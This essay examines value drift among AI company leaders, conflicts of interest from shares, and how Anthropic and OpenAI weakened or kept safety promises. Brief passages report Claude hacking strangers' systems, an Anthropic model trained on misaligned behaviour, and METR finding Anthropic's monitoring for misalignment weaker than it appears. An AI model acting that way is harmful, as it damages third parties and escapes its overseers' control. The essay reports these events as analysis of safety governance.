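In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) followed up 38 people he had met during his first year in effective altruism. He sorted them by how large a part the movement played in their lives, using donations of about 50% or 10% of income as rough labels. Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still at about the same level. Most of those who left the 50% group dropped to the 10% level, so perhaps only two of the 16 gave up altogether. Many of the people who drifted had been very confident that they would not.

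Surveys cover more people but follow them less closely. About 1,500 people took the movement's 2014 survey, and 885 respondents to the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* used comparisons like this to estimate that about 60% of effective altruists stay for four to five years. Matching email addresses between surveys gave a much lower figure.

The 10% pledge leaves a better record, because Giving What We Can asks its members to report their donations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023. The percentage who record any donation t years after pledging is roughly

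**27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52^t**

This gives 59% in the first year, 44% a year later and 29% after five years, with almost no fall after that.

| Source | People covered | Still committed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie | 38 acquaintances | 45% at the same level after five years | He chose and judged them himself |
| Rethink Priorities, comparing surveys | About 1,500 respondents | About 60% after four to five years | Includes early members who missed the first survey |
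| Rethink Priorities, matching emails | 2015 respondents who gave an address | 15% after three years | People change addresses or skip a survey |
| Whitfield | People who pledged in 2013–2023 | About 29% recording donations after five years | Some give without recording it |

Whitfield surveyed people who had not recorded donations to find out how many had given anyway. Of the 48 who answered, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities in 2023. But when he followed up with people who had not answered, all six who gave a figure said zero. He concluded that perhaps 40% of active pledgers had donated to such charities that year. Most of the few who answered the follow-up said that they lacked income or planned to give later, neither of which means abandoning the pledge. But Whitfield warned that they were probably not typical of the people who never replied.

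These figures don't look unusually bad for a social movement. In a rough comparison, *Retention in EA* found that volunteers in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, had probably dropped out faster than effective altruists do.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of q, because none of them measures drift among executives. They mostly count people who stopped giving or taking part, whereas a leader who drifts may stay in the job and keep talking about safety. Savoie deliberately ignored changes of cause, so someone who moved from AI safety to making models more capable would count as stable.

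People with close ties to the movement seem to stay longest. Of 69 people at a retreat in 2014, about ten had left the movement six years later, but none of the 14 staff had. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who had drifted often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. A founder of an AI company who has believed in the cause for 15 years and married someone in the movement is therefore unlikely to leave it. But if commitment depends on the people someone spends time with, and those people join a company with its own aims, the founder's commitment may shift to the company.

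### What money does to judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments based on a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. In each pair of players, one took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Both read the same evidence and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for guessing accurately. The players on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 more than those on the driver's side, although fooling themselves could cost them the bonus.

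In another version, some players learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who had known from the start. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading the evidence, before they have to argue for anything. A chief executive who already owns shares in the company will read every report on a model's dangers in the same position as the players who knew their side from the start. The experiments used students and small sums of money, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in a boardroom.

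The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest, which can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the person's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they also had to disclose this. The people who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and did worse than people who weren't told. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Disclosure worked better in later experiments where advisers could avoid the conflict, because having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it.

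AI leaders often disclose their conflicts of interest, as Karnofsky does. Listeners who hear his disclosure know to be careful, but not how much to discount what he says.

If a decision to delay a model cut Anthropic's share price by 10% from its listing price, each founder would lose about $2 billion. Charities would bear about $1.6 billion of that loss, because the founders have promised to give away most of their shares. The promise makes them less selfish but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a sincere altruist might fight harder for $1.6 billion of malaria nets and safety research than for personal wealth. Anthropic adds to this conflict by matching early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their shares, according to one of its employees.

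Some people do resist. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

Before Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, he recognized that working there could distort his incentives. He said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value, but admitted that some risk would remain.

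Some readers wanted him to refuse the shares. One argued that no one should stand to lose a fortune by giving a judgement that might lead a company to stop training a model. An Anthropic employee replied that he hardly thought about the value of his own shares when he argued for commercially costly decisions, and that he could do a lot of good by donating them. Another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. The lawsuit experiments support this point, since the players were trying to guess accurately and still got it wrong.

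A better argument for keeping shares is that they can make someone more persuasive inside the company. Colleagues are more likely to believe an employee who asks them to accept a loss if that employee will share it. Outside the company, owning shares may make someone less persuasive, because people often assume that warnings about AI are a way of selling it.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But he was not willing to turn down that much money lightly. He mentioned donations as well as personal reasons, such as security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He also worried that if only safety staff gave up shares, good researchers who care about money might choose to work on capabilities instead. He decided to accept the shares for now, talk to colleagues and friends, and give them up later if that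 seemed right.

He is unusually candid about wanting the money, and his point about safety staff is good, but it is a stronger argument for paying them the same amount in cash than for his own decision. He was joining to help decide how Claude should behave, and outsiders may one day need his opinion on whether a model is safe, so being clearly free of a conflict of interest would matter more in his case than in most. His plan also leaves the decision to his future self, whose judgement is what is in doubt. Anthropic's value has since risen several times over, so giving up the shares would now cost him far more.

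### Colleagues and status

Carlsmith negotiated terms to protect his public writing. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He said that no longer being able to write roughly what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

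These are generous terms for an employee, but they protect him only from a formal veto. Carlsmith recognised that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could also keep him quiet. A friendly conversation with the communications staff about a draft might do so too.

He also worried that the company might be something of an echo chamber. He had heard complaints that people at Anthropic were prone to groupthink and overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives, but he couldn't judge these complaints from outside. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views. He would not promise to resist every change that brought his views closer to his colleagues', because some of their beliefs might be true. That is reasonable. He also published his views before he joined, so outsiders can compare them with what he says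 later.

Daily work may change people more than argument does. One reader of Savoie's figures thought people usually change their behavior first and their values afterwards. A chief executive who spends years raising money and beating competitors could easily come to care about winning for its own sake.

Status is harder to study than money, and there is little direct evidence about it in AI companies. The employee who defended keeping his shares thought many other things biased him too, including his secure, prestigious job and being among the people who know what is going on. Chief executives have much more status. Presidents invite them to the White House, and a single essay by one of them can dominate the news. They can sell their shares or put them in a trust, but they can't give up their fame that way. Some of their status also comes from effective altruists who admire them for being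 where the important decisions happen, so if they resigned, they could lose the respect of the people best placed to support that choice.

### Who leaves and who is dismissed

A company's values can change even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose that 40 of its 100 senior staff are very worried about AI, and that each year 20% of the worried staff leave but only 10% of the others do. After three years, the worried staff's share of those who remain would have fallen from 40% to 32%. It would fall further if the company filled the vacancies with less worried people or promoted less worried people faster. Later leaders would probably come from this less worried group.

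Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever until both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web reports. In reply, Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

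Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's view that other safety researchers had left because they thought OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence without being ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what those people could publish. He had left in protest himself, so he may have attributed his own reasons to the others.

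Worried employees have left Anthropic too. Jacob Coxon's resignation was the most famous case, but Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, had resigned earlier in 2026. According to ABC15, Sharma suggested that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided what it did.

Dismissals can have a stronger effect on the people who stay. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been urging AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning, which researchers read to see what the model is doing.

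Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. While looking for the source of a leak about its model designs, OpenAI's investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

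The three say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, says the company told him the problem was how he did so, but gave no details. Balesni says it told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

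OpenAI denies punishing dissent. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. It said it had championed their voices and agreed with them that researchers must remain able to monitor advanced models. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

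Outsiders can't settle this. A company may have good legal reasons to say little about former staff, but the three researchers can't answer a charge nobody has spelled out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

The effect on the remaining staff may not depend much on OpenAI's motives. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has an obvious interest in it, but the fear would be understandable when nobody knows exactly what the three did wrong. A chief executive whose staff are afraid would hear fewer objections, and could mistake their silence for agreement.

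### Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose goal was to automate all work, starting by building simulated workplaces where AI companies could train their models. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Some people who had relied on Epoch AI's research felt betrayed that its former staff were helping to speed up the technology they had been measuring.

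The change clearly favoured the founders' interests. They owned part of a company whose potential market, they said, was everything the world spends on wages, about $60 trillion a year. On that evidence alone, Mechanize looks like a classic case of drift.

The other two tests suggest the opposite. In 2023, Barnett had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in AI development. Erdil and Besiroglu had written that year about how automation might cause explosive economic growth, and both expected full automation to take longer than many people in AI safety did. They now said that automating work would make people enormously richer. They would probably have accepted that reason in 2023, because they were already making similar arguments.

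Considered disagreement therefore seems the better explanation. Many of the founders' critics probably assumed that people who worked on AI trends with a safety funder's money shared its worries. But a public record that starts in 2023 can't show whether the founders' values had shifted before then, and a person's interests can affect which of several sincere beliefs they act on. Funders who want aligned leaders should ask candidates what they believe and what would change their minds, instead of guessing from where they have worked.

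### Safeguards

A leader could write down exit conditions before taking the job. The conditions should be specific, such as "I will resign if we release a model that failed our own test for biological weapons, unless outside experts agree that it is safe." A vague condition like "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is much easier to explain away, because leaders rarely think their own company has become reckless. The leader should publish the conditions, or give them to someone who has permission to say publicly when one has been met.

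Carlsmith does part of this in his public post. He commits to admitting his mistake and leaving if he concludes that he was wrong to join, but he sets out few specific conditions apart from his freedom to write. He also thought he was more likely to leave for better work elsewhere than over the ethics of working at an AI company. Anyone who leaves needs to be able to explain why. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped people from criticising it, and that it no longer uses or enforces them.

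The lawsuit experiments suggest another use for writing. Telling players about self-serving bias did not help, because they thought it affected only the other side. But when players had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Once a year, a chief executive could write the best case for stopping and show it to the board. This would take little effort, though nobody has tested it on chief executives.

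Cash pay removes the direct link between a safety decision and an employee's wealth, but employees still depend on their salary. It also doesn't help founders much, because they receive their shares when the company is worth very little. Founders could instead divest by selling their shares and investing the money elsewhere. Carlsmith already held other AI stocks, and avoiding those too would rule out much of the technology industry.

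Anthropic's founders are unusually well placed to divest. Founders normally lose control of a company as they sell their shares, but Anthropic's founders get their control mainly from the Class F share. They could therefore sell most of what they own, put the part meant for charity in an irrevocable fund, and still run Anthropic. Savoie recommends such funds to ordinary donors because a donor who becomes less generous can't take the money back. A fund that kept its Anthropic shares would preserve the conflict of interest, so it should sell them too. Selling so much would probably alarm investors, but the founders could reduce the alarm by announcing a fixed schedule in advance.

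Outside advisers can notice changes that a leader and close colleagues miss. They should not be old friends of the leader, hope for a job at the company or depend on its founders' donations, which rules out a large share of the people in AI safety. They also need to see confidential information, and the dismissals at OpenAI show that staff can risk their jobs by talking to outsiders without clear rules. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A leader who wants honest advice should set such rules before needing the advice, and should let the advisers take their concerns to whoever can remove the leader.

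## Safety promises under commercial and political pressure

A leader's goals are private, but outsiders can check whether a company kept its public promises once doing so became difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened safety promises that they once presented as firm. Both have also given up money or time for the sake of safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic also promised to manage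 its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By then Anthropic had relaxed some smaller requirements. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, though it judged the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

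Anthropic's change to its security policy in May 2025 is harder to defend. The policy required extra security against theft for models that might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had already excluded sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats this security had to stop, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. But employees with access are among the people best placed to steal a model, and a company that lowers a requirement just before it takes effect seems to be fitting the rule to what it has managed to build.

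On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

| | Until February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model | No automatic stop |
| If a rival takes greater risks | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic promises a delay only in limited circumstances |
| Measures the whole industry needs | Not listed separately | Listed, but Anthropic doesn't promise to take them alone |
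| Regular reporting | On individual models | On all its models together, plus a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By that account, Anthropic has not promised to stop if it is level with its rivals or slightly behind, however dangerous its models seem.

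In April, after readers found parts of the new text unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which is true of any company. A more substantive change later that month lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the structure of the February rewrite.

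### What Anthropic and its critics said about the change

GovAI identifies two main justifications. The first is a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to careless ones. The second is that if crossing a threshold means halting a product worth billions, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to find that it hasn't.

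The second justification explains well what was wrong with the old policy, and it fits the lawsuit experiments, where people who knew their side in advance misjudged the evidence. But it doesn't justify dropping the promise to stop, because Anthropic could have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky gave his own explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published on the day of the rewrite. He expected some people to be upset because they had thought that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none like them. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic did warn that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without comparable ones, and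 added that it would then press the American government to act.

Critics remembered the promise differently. One commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment, in contrast to vaguer talk about not pushing the frontier, and had said the critic should hold the company to it. This critic thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent, but another disagreed, noting that he had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

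Zvi Mowshowitz thought the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so he thought the policy depended entirely on trust. He approved of some parts, including the regular risk reports and a renewed requirement to guard against insiders. But he argued that while Anthropic is in the lead, it should at least match the rules it recommends for the whole industry. If it did not, he thought, voluntary self-governance would have largely failed.

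Karnofsky is right about what the policy says, but the critics are right that it gave a different impression. Few people who took a job or made a donation because of the policy will have given much weight to a footnote. Much the same had happened with Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier. That first episode could have been carelessness, but after the second, Anthropic's supporters have good reason to read the exceptions before relying on anything its staff tell them.

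### A threshold met in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI's contribution to double the pace of progress. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

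The company had good reason not to wait for firmer evidence. Benchmark results measure research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and according to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

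Under the 2025 version of the policy, reaching a comparable threshold required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to continue without them. Under the current version, it has plans instead, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

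Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety work was still unsatisfactory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

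Anthropic's delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without making binding commitments. No rule forced Anthropic to delay its next product, and a newly listed company doesn't do that without good reason. But Anthropic decided how long to wait and will decide in January whether it has waited long enough, and outsiders have no agreed standard for checking either decision.

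### OpenAI's promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise should have become easier to keep every year as the company acquired more. If it had 100 units of computing power at the start and 1,000 later, the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%.

Yet Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using its 20% share. The company had apparently never settled how to calculate that share or when the team would receive it, which made the promise hard to enforce.

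In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI also made its safety framework depend on its rivals. It wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and conclude that loosening its rules would not meaningfully increase them. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

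The last condition may not achieve much. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of misuse attempts and a careless rival's block 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more careful than its rival. If every leading company adopts a clause like this, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one, the reverse of a race to the top. The duty to announce a change is more useful, because it gives critics and officials a chance to object.

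### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic kept another promise at much greater risk to itself. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human in charge.

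Negotiations broke down in late February. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers a foreign adversary might control. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it.

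Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and military contractors had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The direct loss was small for a company that investors would value at more than a trillion dollars nine months later. But its leaders could not have known that things would turn out so well. Customers who also worked for the government might have left, and a hostile administration could have found other ways to punish the company.

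Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. That ruling is still in effect, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

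The other court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and make the model refuse military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

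In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any it disliked. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors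 do for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

Anthropic's refusal came within days of its rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the reasoning behind the two decisions is hard to reconcile. If a promise to stop is pointless when rivals carry on, then so is refusing to help with surveillance when another company will take the contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, though it said the deal contained similar limits.

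One possible explanation is moral. People often accept limits on what they will do themselves, whatever others do, but judge a pause by its effect on the world. Another is commercial. Anthropic could survive losing one customer but might not have survived halting training for a year. Both probably played a part, and the second suggests that the refusal is weaker evidence than Anthropic's admirers would like of its willingness to stop training a dangerous model.

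### Counting the cases

Amodei believes that Anthropic's sacrifices far outweigh its failures. He argued this in October in reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the exchange. Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June so that selected partners could first use them to fix security flaws. The delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. He also said that its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

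Calvin's list included the rewritten policy and about $500 billion in deals for computing power. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration". The company later withdrew that description. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and its leaked bill better.

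Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Outsiders cannot easily check this. For example, a company short of computing power might have limited access to an expensive new model anyway.

The table puts these cases beside the others. It includes only the better-known ones, so the totals prove little.

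| Case | Promised in advance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Yes | Kept, with a serious lapse |
| Anthropic's goal of better internal tests for jailbreaks | Yes | Met three months early |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos-class models | No | About four months |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | No | At least six weeks |
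| OpenAI's pause in training GPT-6 Astra | No | About two weeks |
| Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell short | Yes | Replaced in 2026 |
| Anthropic's security against insiders | Yes | Narrowed in 2025, strengthened in 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power for superalignment | Yes | Reportedly not kept |
| OpenAI's safeguards regardless of rivals | Yes | Made conditional in 2025 |

Anthropic failed to notice the lapse in its biological filters for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Good intentions did not prevent the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the jailbreak goal, which was to find more weaknesses in the company's own filters than all the participants in its public bounty programme. The company completed the work in October 2026.

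Adding up the good and bad cases makes the companies look too good. An unpromised delay can only count in a company's favour, because nobody would have noticed if it hadn't happened. Of the seven advance promises, the companies kept three and weakened or broke four. The three they kept were narrower and mostly under their own control. These companies do make sacrifices for safety, but they have been much less reliable when they promised to make one later without knowing how large it would be.

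### Samin's accusations

In late 2025, Mikhail Samin published a long critique of Anthropic, concluding that people should not trust the company unless its governance changed. The claims he supports with documents are stronger than his claims about what Anthropic's leaders were thinking.

| Accusation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Secret non-disparagement agreements | Anthropic admitted using them and stopped | That it wanted to hide safety problems |
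| Unannounced changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Later versions left out the promise to plan financially for a pause | That leaders hoped nobody would notice |
| Lobbying against regulation | Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 | That it wanted no effective law |
| Breaking a promise not to push the frontier | Several people remember private assurances | That Amodei meant them as a promise |
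| Seeking money from Gulf states | Amodei told staff in 2025 that Anthropic would do so | That the investors will influence the company |

The non-disparagement agreements, which stopped departing staff from criticising the company, are the most damaging because they made every other accusation harder to check. OpenAI's agreements became public in May 2024. The company had threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign. Altman apologised and dropped the practice.

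That summer, people outside Anthropic reported that it had used similar agreements and had required some former staff to keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic had included such terms in some severance agreements but had never tied them to shares already earned. He accepted that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission, and suggested that they had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, disagreed, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed. Anthropic then released people from these terms.

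Anthropic's secret agreements were milder than OpenAI's, and the company corrected them quickly once they became public. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders, and they were asking the public to trust their own company more. It is hard to see why they needed critics to tell them such agreements were wrong.

Samin's complaint about Anthropic's lobbying needs more care, because the company later supported a federal power to block models, which a company opposed to all effective regulation would not have done. Samin also argued that Anthropic would give up its commitments when they became inconvenient. Since he wrote, the strongest evidence for that view has been the February 2026 rewrite, and the strongest evidence against it has been the Pentagon dispute.

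### METR's review of the risk report

The rewritten policy relies heavily on risk reports, so it matters whether outsiders believe them. On 20 October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That section of the August report covers the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. The researchers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from this cause had been low as of July.

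They agreed mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had kept out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

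Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but that reason stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic's business is to improve them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument, beginning with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found.

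Anthropic's reassurance about risk has also weakened. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited the models' limited capabilities in assessing that risk. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that METR's embedded evaluators now have, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It asked for minor wording changes but removed nothing. Anthropic also deserves credit for using the August report to admit mistakes that a company wanting only to look safe would probably have kept to itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that these included training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production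 run and failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources.

### Drift, new information or an impossible promise

There are three possible explanations for the weakened promises: the leaders' values drifted, they learned something, or they promised what no single company could deliver. Each fits some cases better than others.

Drift best explains why OpenAI failed to provide the computing power it had promised. The company controlled the amount, which became a smaller sacrifice every year, and it never said it had learned anything that made the research less necessary. Its leaders had apparently come to care more about other uses for the chips, unless they had never taken the promise very seriously. Anthropic's change to its insider rule in 2025 also had nothing to do with what rivals were doing. The timing suggests that Anthropic made the change for commercial convenience,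 though a single relaxed rule is much weaker evidence of drift than OpenAI's failure.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that the judgements involved were more subjective than it liked. This is a good reason to replace sharp thresholds with broader reports, but not to drop the promise to stop, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous needs to be more cautious.

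Anthropic's defence rests mainly on the remaining argument, that no company can keep the world's risk low while its rivals race ahead. That is true, but Anthropic had promised only to hold back its own models, which it could have done at any time by accepting the consequences. It had changed its mind about whether keeping that promise would do any good.

That opinion may well be correct, but it was also very convenient for Anthropic, which listed its shares nine months later. The company later fought the Pentagon, gave METR access and delayed a model when no rule required it to, which is evidence against the simplest story of drift. The rewrite looks more like Anthropic correcting a promise it should never have made so firmly.

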